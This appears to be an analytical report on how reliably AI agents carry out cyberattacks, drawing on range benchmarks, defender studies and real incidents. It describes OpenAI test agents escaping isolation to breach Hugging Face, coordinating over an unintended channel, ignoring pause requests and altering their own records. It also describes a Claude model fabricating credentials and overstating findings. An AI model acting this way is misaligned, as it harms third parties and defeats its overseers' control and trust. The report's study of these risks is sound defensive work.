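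About two-thirds of the 18 models in the index reliably got into the network from outside, but most stalled before taking full control. Booz Allen suspects that the remaining gap may be due to engineering rather than the models' abilities, because a Claude Sonnet model with a specialised scaffold rivalled Claude Mythos. If so, an index of models without such scaffolds understates what a complete system could do.

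Booz Allen repeated every test but doesn't state how many times, so "every attempt" could mean three or thirty. It also doesn't publish success rates for the scaffold experiment. The ranking shows how far different models got, but it can't be used to calculate a confidence interval like those for AISI's ranges.

### More machines and more dead ends

In The Last Ones, AISI arranged the weaknesses in a sequence. Real networks contain many machines that don't help an attacker advance, so an agent has to work out which ones are worth attacking. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used eight networks with 15 to 23 internal machines each. Only 43 of the 156 machines were on an attack route. In the hardest version of the test, the agent received only the address of its entry point. It could take up to 500 actions within two hours.

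GPT-5.5 did best of the six models. It compromised 31.7% of the targets in an average attempt and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. These figures count targets within networks, not completed attacks, so they are more comparable to AISI's average steps than to its completion rates. The best agents took over nearly everything on some networks but got no further than the entry point on others.

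GPT-5.5 missed 68.3% of the targets in an average attempt and missed 56.1% in all three attempts, so about four in five of its misses were on targets it never compromised. That looks more like inability than bad luck, although one obstacle early in a network can put every later target out of reach. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, its success rate rose only to 46.3%. Finding a route through the network was therefore part of the problem, but the agent still failed in more than half of cases when much of that work had been done for it.

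Results also varied from one attempt to the next. Against one machine, GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt and succeeded in another by taking a different approach. Qwen-3.7-Max compromised 19.5% of the targets in its first attempt but averaged 13.0% over three, so a single-attempt test would have overstated its ability by half.

Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many actions on machines with no usable weakness. The agents also missed information they needed for the next stage because they didn't thoroughly search the systems they had already compromised. Both problems matter less on a range where most machines are part of the attack route.

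The same model, GPT-5.5, completed about 69% of the steps on The Last Ones. Dead ends and defences probably explain part of the difference, but so does the budget. GPT-5.5's average attempt on these eight networks used about 37 million tokens and lasted 85 minutes, while AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. The Astra models' fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so neither model would have completed it under the two-hour limit used here.

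### When something fights back

Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built had antivirus software, decoy machines or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. Agents could adapt when software blocked them, but they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. Any one of these mistakes could end an attack on a real network, although none would matter on a range without defenders.

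*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of active defence more directly, by adding AI defenders to several simulated networks of up to about 30 machines. Attacking agents' success rates, which varied by network and model, ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them. On a simulated military network of 15 machines, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking any machine during a 48-minute test. On a corporate network, the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

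These defenders all worked from the same general instructions, which were not tailored to the network each was protecting. The study attributes the weaker result on the corporate network to this lack of tailoring. Booz Allen reports an even larger effect, saying its own defensive methods cut attackers' success by more than 95%, but it gives no run counts or test design for that figure.

Both studies predate the Astra models, which might do better against the same defenders. But the Astra models might be less dependable there than they were on Zero Energy. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice the attack.

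## What has happened on real networks?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing the attack. The case shows that agents can carry out a long intrusion on a real network, but their success rate is unknown because nobody has a full count of the failed attempts. In most other known incidents, people and AI shared the work, and investigators could seldom say exactly how they divided it.

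### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

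People did the rest of the work and made most of the decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign that ran its full course, people made 120 to 180 such decisions. The real number was probably lower, since few of the attacks succeeded.

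The human decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the next stage. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on it.

A person who works for ten minutes in four hours does little of the work but can still stop a mistake from ruining the attack. The 80% to 90% figure therefore measures how much labour the attackers saved, not how likely the AI was to finish without them. Removing the operators would have changed little if they approved everything the AI proposed, but most of the successful intrusions might have failed without them if they often corrected it. The most helpful figure would be how often the operators rejected a recommendation, which Anthropic doesn't report.

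Some evidence suggests that the operators' checks mattered. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Testers have seen similar false reports of success in hacking exercises. The same model found real weaknesses and working credentials in other cases, so the problem is unreliability more than lack of skill.

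PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described scepticism about the report among security specialists, and some critics complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. The complaint is fair, because the report names no victims, gives no exact number of intrusions, and doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at 80% to 90%. It also omits the technical traces that other companies would need to search their own records for the same attackers. Anthropic corrected its announcement a day after publishing it. The original gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second, and the corrected version describes thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

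Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude. But if it only wanted to advertise its model's power, it would have had little reason to mention the invented credentials.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it described as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). At the time, it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models on ExploitGym, the exploit-development benchmark, with reduced safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

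The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". By that account, the intrusion meets the definition of an autonomous campaign, so Bengio and colleagues' statement that nobody had reported one no longer holds.

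People did create the conditions for the incident. OpenAI asked the agents to exploit software, removed safeguards, and let some of them do an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. It also gave them tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some that were stuck turned to increasingly risky ways of getting an answer.

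According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents first ran their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers on July 11. In less than 13 hours, their access grew from one small part of the system to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of linked servers). By the end, they had run commands on 41 servers, taken full control of at least one, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

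Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. One agent proposed a change to private source code, but the proposal was closed without reaching any released product. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the first command. OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. An alert from its monitoring led to the discovery on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the intrusion a day later.

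### Did the agents reach their goal?

OpenAI has described the outcome in different ways. In July, it wrote that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". Its technical report states that the agents completed their objectives, but its August summary adds that they did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

An outside investigation supports the last of these. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool it.

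The intrusion therefore succeeded end to end as a break-in but failed as a way to cheat on the test. The break-in is more important for judging what agents could do for a spy or a thief, who would want the access and the data for their own sake. The agents also had to find their own way in, which AISI's hardest range did not fully test.

### How an attack survived thousands of failures

The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis, reported that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. Hugging Face said that most of these actions "failed" and "went nowhere" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

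The formula p^N can't describe an attack in which most actions fail if N is the number of actions. If each action had even a 0.1% chance of ending the attack, the attack would have survived 17,600 actions only about twice in 100 million tries. Nearly all the failures must have left the agents able to try something else, which fits the earlier model in which agents can repair their errors.

The number of agents also helped. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not intended them to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent's discoveries were available to the others, so its progress wasn't lost when its run ended. Early on July 12, a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, including those of every agent METR had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. METR could not determine why. Activity dropped sharply,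 but other agents were still taking private data that evening and reached the company's source code on July 13.

Some of the agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work, and others crashed their own machines during experiments. The attack got as far as it did even though many of the agents were unreliable. Most ranges test one agent at a time, so they would miss this effect.

An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every run on AISI's hardest range, played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated a break-in method that another agent had already demonstrated, but the system denied its attempts to go further. The research model may have done more because it was more persistent, but OpenAI also described it as "even more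 capable", so the incident doesn't show whether persistence or raw ability mattered more.

### How many runs did not do this?

Public information gives only a rough estimate of the share of agents that joined the attack. METR writes that OpenAI's experiments launched "tens of thousands of agents" from several models. The 700 that joined would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 1.4% of 50,000.

Neither figure is a success rate. Most of the agents had tasks they could solve, never found the shared channel and had no reason to attack anyone. The 700 that attacked did so jointly, so they can't count as 700 separate attempts. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the channel for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The share that took part depends heavily on which agents are included, and it measures willingness and opportunity more than skill.

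METR's data also cover only agents that used the channel at some point, so an agent that tried to reach an outside company alone and failed would not appear. OpenAI mentions "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" but doesn't say how many. METR also had to rely on AI models that it calls often unreliable for much of the reading, and about 7% of the agents had altered parts of their own records.

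The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and OpenAI found a few more such cases from other tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Attacks on governments and companies since July

Other attackers have used agents deliberately. Over four days in July 2026, hackers attacked government bodies in Taiwan with a system built from open-source AI agents. Dream, the Israeli AI company that discovered the attack, reported that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records (John Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, CNN, 2026).

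Commentators disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026), but it described a "hybrid approach" that combined agents with conventional hacking. The ministry's description seems safer, because Dream itself credited the agents with automating much of the intrusion, not all of it. No one has published how many decisions people made during the attack.

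The scale of the damage is also uncertain. Mapping a system shows what is in it but falls far short of controlling it. According to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the ministry said that the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident. If Dream's account is right, the hackers had taken personnel records by then.

Security companies have described further cases. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported that the firm TrendAI analysed three campaigns that mixed autonomous and AI-assisted attacks, one of which used 44 agents against targets in Japan. The number of agents reflects how the attackers divided the work among programs and does not measure how much people still did. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig described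 an attacker who used an AI agent to get from a first weak point to an internal database in four moves and copied the database within an hour. Sysdig's researchers call it the first AI-driven intrusion they have recorded.

In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. This took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026), which cites a Washington Post story. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited set of internal information, but not users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating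 what the findings meant for national security.

Cathedral's agents evidently did much of the work, but press accounts don't establish whether people picked the software to attack, chose among the leads or stepped in when an agent got stuck. The 12 hours covers only the time the agents had been running, not any time people spent preparing them. Cathedral has a reason to stress its agents' independence, because the announcement is also an advertisement for them.

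The two best-documented cases are at opposite ends of the range of human involvement. Operators in the 2025 espionage campaign made several decisions for each attack, while nobody made any in the attack on Hugging Face. The cases are ten months apart, but the large difference between them doesn't reflect a single trend, because they involved different models and very different amounts of computing, and the attack on Hugging Face was an unintended result of a test.

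### Agents beside professional testers

Authorised tests on live networks show more clearly than incidents who took part and what each participant tried. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of the ten professionals. Other agents, which used existing scaffolds, did worse than most of the professionals.

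About 82% of the reports ARTEMIS submitted were valid. Agents in general produced more false findings than the professionals, a milder form of the problem Anthropic saw in the espionage campaign. They were also cheaper. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

The comparison shows that agents can do useful work on a large, untidy network where nobody has planted the flaws. It doesn't measure whole attacks, because participants scored points for the vulnerabilities they found and didn't have to reach a final goal. The university had also agreed to the test, so nobody was trying to remove the participants from the network.

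### Detection as a second way to fail

On an undefended range, a run fails because the agent makes a fatal mistake, lacks a necessary skill or exhausts its budget. On a defended network, it can also fail because somebody notices the attack and stops it. If the agent has a chance f of failing by itself in each hour and the defenders have a chance d of stopping it in each hour, its chance of completing an attack that takes T hours is

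success = (1 − f)^T × (1 − d)^T

Even an agent that never makes a fatal mistake (f = 0) becomes less likely to succeed the longer it takes, because defenders have more time to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra look equally reliable on AISI's hardest range, but their median runs there took 15.4 and 42.6 hours. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping an attack in each hour, attacks of those lengths would succeed 45% and 11% of the time, respectively, even without fatal mistakes.

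Retrying also becomes risky. Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds 5% of the time, and that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the agent caught and removed. With unlimited time and no defenders, the agent always gets past the step eventually. With defenders, its chance of getting past the step before they stop it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%

Over 32 such steps, the chance of completing the attack falls from 100% to about 0.4%. These values are invented, but they show how an agent that relies on trial and error can succeed every time on a cyber range and almost never on a closely monitored network. The same effect may explain why AI defenders cut attackers' success so sharply in the simulated networks described earlier.

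Real defenders have been slower than this example assumes. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses AI to pick out serious signals from routine ones, caught the intrusion, but the agents had been running commands for about two days, much of it over a weekend, by the time the company cut off access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. Anthropic's monitoring caught part of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic blocked the access the same day, but the agents had already reached salaries and internal messages.

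An alert stops an attack only if the people responding understand what is happening. On June 27, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents in an ExploitGym test. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. After a second alert on July 5, they took the affected system offline, removed credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and within a day agents had found another way to reach the internet. The people responding to the second alert had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another.

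A company that runs a model can also detect and block attackers who use it through its service. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign from activity on its own service and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own machines, although the open-weight models AISI tested were worse at carrying out whole attacks.

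Defenders can use agents too. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the record of the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so it switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. How much defenders can hinder a long autonomous attack therefore depends on their preparation as well as on the agent's ability to avoid notice.

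### Why incidents give no success rate

Nobody has a full count of the attempts behind these cases, only fragments of one.

| Case | Published figures | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets and "a handful" of intrusions | The exact number of intrusions, and the number of attacks that Anthropic's bans cut short |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 17,600 actions and 700 participating agents | The exact number of agents launched, and attempts by agents outside the group |
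| Taiwan, July 2026 | 21 systems mapped, 85 accounts and 2,500 records | Systems and accounts that the agents tried without success |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | One company entered in under 12 hours | Other companies tried, and earlier attempts on the same one |

The espionage campaign comes closest to giving a usable success rate. If "a handful" means three to six, the attackers got into 10% to 20% of their targets. But people helped with every successful attack, so an agent working alone could have done much worse. Anthropic's bans may also have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded later. The targets ranged from technology companies to government agencies, and some were probably harder to enter than others. The figure also covers only one group's results with one model in 2025.

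Failed attempts rarely become public. A company that blocks an intruder at the first step has little reason to investigate who or what it was, and an agent's failed probes can look much like the automated scanning that any machine on the internet receives.

Selective disclosure can make almost any success rate look high. Suppose agents attack 10,000 targets and succeed 1% of the time. If victims disclose half of the successful attacks and one in a thousand of the failed ones, the public record will contain 50 successes and about 10 failures, an apparent success rate of 83%. If the true rate were 10%, the apparent rate would be 98%, so a tenfold difference in reliability would hardly be visible.

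Successful attacks that nobody detects are also missing from every count, so the most capable attacks may be the least likely to come to light. The record favours attacks that went far enough to matter but were noisy enough for someone to catch. It also favours victims and developers who choose to publish, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts attacks or actions. The Hugging Face intrusion succeeded even though most of the 17,600 actions taken by some 700 agents failed. AISI avoids this problem on its ranges by fixing the target, the goal and the budget before each run, but nobody fixes them for a real attack.

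Model developers are in the best position to narrow the gap. They have records of the runs on their own services, including failed ones, and could publish how many accounts attempted intrusions and how far each one got. But Anthropic notes that it can observe only the use of Claude. A developer also often can't tell from its own records whether a claimed intrusion really happened, particularly when the model invents some of its results.

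## Does an attacker need a reliable agent?

An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if attempts take little money or effort and one success is enough. This is the main objection to calling reliability the bottleneck. The objection is strongest for criminals who don't care which organisations they break into. It is much weaker for a spy who wants one particular network, or for a military unit that can't risk damaging the wrong one.

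### What an unreliable agent costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so

cost per success = c / p

Under this formula, unreliability only raises the cost of each success. An agent that succeeds half as often costs twice as much per success, and halving model prices would cancel the increase. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, an agent that succeeded in one run out of 20 would cost $3,360 per success, about the same as 56 hours of a professional tester's time at $60 an hour.

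Wiz Research and Irregular scored their web challenges by cost per success. They say this measure applies only when attackers can choose among many systems, can retry without consequences and need only an occasional success. It leaves out the cost of developing an agent, fitting it to a target and having people supervise it.

The formula is compatible with the idea that one mistake can ruin a long attack, because p is the chance of getting through every step. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists "attackers only need one success" among the arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the arguments that it favours defenders. Both can be true, because the one success has to be a complete attack.

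### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Repeated attempts on one target help less than the formula suggests, because the targets that survive a first attempt are mostly the hard ones. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. If each attempt costs c, one attempt at every task completes half of them, at an average cost of 2c per success. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt at those raises the total only to 59%, and the average cost per success rises to about 2.5c. If every task had a 50% chance, two attempts would complete 75% and the average cost would stay at 2c.

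Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent that used GPT-5. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the average cost per success from $0.70 to $1.32. Each extra success from the fourth attempt cost about $10, nearly 15 times as much as a success on the first.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports similar shortfalls for other coding agents. The table also includes the reverse-engineering results described earlier. Its last column shows what each agent would have achieved if its attempts had been independent and every task had been equally hard.

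| Agent and type of task | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5, coding | 59.7% | 70.0% (four) | 97% |
| Verdent, coding | 76.1% | 81.2% (three) | 99% |
| USEagent, coding | 33.2% | 49.5% (five) | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reverse engineering | 55.9% | 68.7% (four) | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reverse engineering | 88.0% | 99.2% (four) | Almost 100% |

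Verdent could still see its earlier attempts when it made later ones, so old errors may have carried over. The other agents started afresh each time, and their shortfalls come mainly from differences in task difficulty. The exception is GPT-6 Astra, where nearly all the failures were on tasks it could do.

Switching to another model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding models on chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed in the same chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% that would be expected if the positions were unrelated. On nineteen chains, every model failed all eight attempts. These were coding tasks, not hacking, but an obstacle that stops one model on a network could plausibly stop others too.

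None of this matters much to an attacker who will accept any victim, because they can skip the hard targets. In Huang's example, attempting each of many tasks once costs 2c per success on average, however much the tasks differ. But an attacker who needs a particular organisation may find that it is one of the hard targets, where further attempts achieve little.

Successes can also cluster. Lohn points out that many organisations depend on the same software and so share its weaknesses. An agent that can exploit one of these weaknesses may succeed against many organisations.

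### Failures that the target notices

A failed attempt costs an attacker little, according to Lohn, unless it reveals techniques or infrastructure in a way that makes later attempts harder. The calculation used earlier for retrying a single step also works for whole attacks. If a share a of failed attempts leads the target to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding against that target is

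p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Reliability matters when failed attempts have consequences. If they have none, an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts can keep trying until it gets in. If half of its failures get it shut out, its chance of ever getting in falls to 18%, while an agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts still has a 95% chance.

A failed attack on one organisation can also protect others. Defenders share what they learn about new techniques, often automatically, and Lohn notes that more attempts give them more chances to trace attacks to their source. An attacker with thousands of targets therefore can't treat the attempts as independent.

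Other evidence suggests that failed attempts often do an attacker little harm. Wiz Research and Irregular thought that four or five runs against a website were unlikely to set off alarms, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face failed thousands of times before the company cut them off. A failed attempt can even make the next one easier. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may exploit a system faster and more cheaply if its owner has not fully resolved an earlier intrusion.

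### Successes that aren't real

Stopping at the first success requires knowing that it is one. The retries that Huang studied depended on an automatic check after every attempt. Coding benchmarks provide such a check, but live networks often don't. If an agent reports false successes, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign, somebody has to examine its claims. Suppose that it falsely claims success in a share f of attempts, and that checking each claim costs v. Then

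cost per real success = (c + (p + f)v) / p

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt, succeeds 5% of the time and falsely claims success another 20% of the time. Each success costs $40 before anyone checks the agent's claims. If a person paid $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each claim, the cost per success rises to $140, because the person checks four false claims for every real one. Making the attempts ten times cheaper would reduce the total only to $104. Human time can therefore become the main expense as models get cheaper.

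How hard it is to check an agent's results depends on the attacker's goal. An extortionist can see whether a payment has arrived, but a spy has to judge whether a stolen document is genuine, secret and worth having.

### Which attackers can afford to fail?

Criminals who attack indiscriminately lose the least from a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the workload of a ten-person criminal group that attacks small and medium-sized businesses. It assumes that half of the attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. The group's main limit is staff time, which allows about 150 attempts a year, of which at most about 38 succeed. An agent that succeeded 5% of the time would need about 750 attempts to match that.

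Attackers are already adopting AI agents despite the agents' errors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts a case from the same group, in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass campaign to steal login details in under six hours. The article quotes a prediction that criminals will prefer attacks "faster than we can respond to". Unreliability matters less in a fast campaign, because failures that would have exposed it do little harm if it ends before anyone reacts.

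Ransomware groups, which lock victims' data and demand payment, have more to lose from failure than some other criminals because they need victims to believe that paying will get their data back. The Hacker News' *Why AI does not need to be innovative* (2026) argues that established groups probably see unreliable AI as a liability, since faulty software from one gang could damage the whole trade. It concedes that newer groups such as 0APT cheat victims and other criminals regardless. This is informed opinion rather than evidence of what the groups think, but it suggests that some criminals tolerate failure less than others.

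A spy who wants one organisation's secrets can't pick an easier victim. Every retry meets the same defences and may reveal the spy's identity and tools. Lohn points out that an attacker who wants to stay inside a network may also have to succeed many times if defenders keep finding and expelling them. This is closer to pass^k than to pass@k. Still, the group behind the 2025 campaign failed against most of its targets, so a spy with a long list of targets can also tolerate failure.

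Failure matters most in operations where a mistake could cause unintended damage. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that attackers often get only one try at some stages because defenders are watching. Military users also have to weigh the risks of being identified and of exposing their tools, which no current benchmark measures. The paper cites test scores showing that agents are weak at long attacks. Agents have since completed entire attacks on AISI's ranges, but better scores don't make failure in these operations any less serious.

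Governments also have to consider retaliation. Lohn suggests that decision-makers might want an agent to be more reliable than human experts before they let it act alone, because people normally reserve such decisions for experts. Not every attacker is so careful. Lohn cites WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017 that caused widespread damage.

### People in place of reliability

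An attacker who can't trust an agent to work alone can supervise it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign made a few decisions per target and left most of the labour to AI. In the repair model described earlier, a supervisor who catches errors raises r, the chance that a run gets back on course, even if the agent itself doesn't improve.

*Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a similar division of work in ordinary crime. The security company Bitdefender investigated a ransomware attack on UK schools and concluded that a person had apparently chosen the objectives, while an agent did the repetitive work and interpreted the results. Some commands contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory, which helped Bitdefender recognise that an agent was involved. The agent could often make up for a failed action by trying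 again.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* criticises an "autonomy-first bias" in risk assessment because of cases like this. A test that measures only whether a model can finish an attack alone will miss progress on the few steps that require rare expertise. The shortage of experts protects many organisations. A software company with 50 employees, for example, seldom faces an expert intruder, because people with those skills have more valuable targets. If agents make expert skills widely available, the company loses that protection even if a person directs every attack.

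Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue that agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, a list that does not include reliability. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers may still use tools prone to failure, because many successful attack tools were unreliable at first but still worthwhile at scale.

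By these arguments, an attacker needs less reliability, but still some. Irregular itself writes that "consistent progress" on the difficult steps is what matters. A supervised agent only has to be dependable enough on one step to save its supervisor time, which is much easier than finishing a whole attack. Harm can therefore grow well before agents run campaigns alone, and a count of fully autonomous attacks would not show the increase.

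### How far can supervision scale?

Human supervision limits how many attacks a group can run. If AI does 80% to 90% of the work on each attack, the same staff can handle at most five to ten times as many. The criminal group in the risk model could go from 150 attempts a year to between 750 and 1,500. To run 100 times the original number, its members would have to do no more than 1% of the work on each attempt. False reports of success make this harder because each one takes up their time.

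Lohn therefore treats reliability as necessary for growing beyond this limit. An agent that needs step-by-step guidance can work only as fast as its supervisor, while a reliable and independent one could operate at a scale that no human team could oversee. On this view, reliability affects how much harm a small group can do with agents more than it affects whether agents do harm.

The limit could loosen even without better agents if more people can supervise them. The instructions that Sperisen and colleagues gave their agent took almost no security knowledge to write. But the agent's challenges had clear answers, and judging whether an agent has found something valuable on an unfamiliar network may take more skill than starting the agent.

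### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models and, for some jobs, can also tolerate unreliability. A company searching its own software for flaws can run an agent as often as it likes and discard the failures without alerting anyone. Adkins and colleagues cite a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Fixing flaws before an attack also lowers p for every attacker who would have used them.

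Mistakes do more harm in other defensive work. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* states, "Attackers can afford to be wrong a lot. Defenders can't." An agent that watches a network may miss an intrusion or shut down a healthy system. Lohn gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses. Unreliability holds defenders back more than attackers in these jobs, so more reliable models could help defenders more.

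Whether that would be enough depends partly on the number of attacks. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders have to cut the success rate to a tenth to keep the number of intrusions the same. Large companies may manage this, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most companies have old software, too few security staff and difficulty keeping up with good practice. These companies may be slow to benefit from defensive AI, and they are the easiest victims for a criminal who needs only a few of many attempts to succeed.

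## What do forecasts say, and how have they fared?

AI agents have improved at hacking faster than most forecasters expected, and AISI has revised its trend estimates upwards. Predictions that attacks would soon multiply are harder to score, because the agencies making them give few numbers and rarely say how much of an attack AI would carry out alone. Estimates of capability mostly come from trend lines fitted to test results, while predictions about attacks rely on government analysts' judgement.

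### How a trend line is made

The software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). Peters collected 552 tasks and gave each a human completion time. The tasks ranged from single commands that an expert types in about a second to a competition challenge that took the first successful team 25 hours. Nine models, released between 2019 and June 2025, had one attempt at each task, except that Peters did not run the two oldest on the hacking challenges and counted them as failing all of those.

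The next step was to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. Peters used one from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who have sat different exams:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success falls as questions get harder. METR used human completion time as a proxy for difficulty. If b is the logarithm of that time, the formula becomes the log-logistic curve described earlier. The model's 50% horizon is then e^θ, so estimating its ability also gives its horizon.

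Finally, Peters plotted the horizons of the seven models that had been state of the art against their release dates and fitted an exponential trend. If horizons double every D months, the time they take to grow from h₁ to h₂ is

D × log₂(h₂/h₁)

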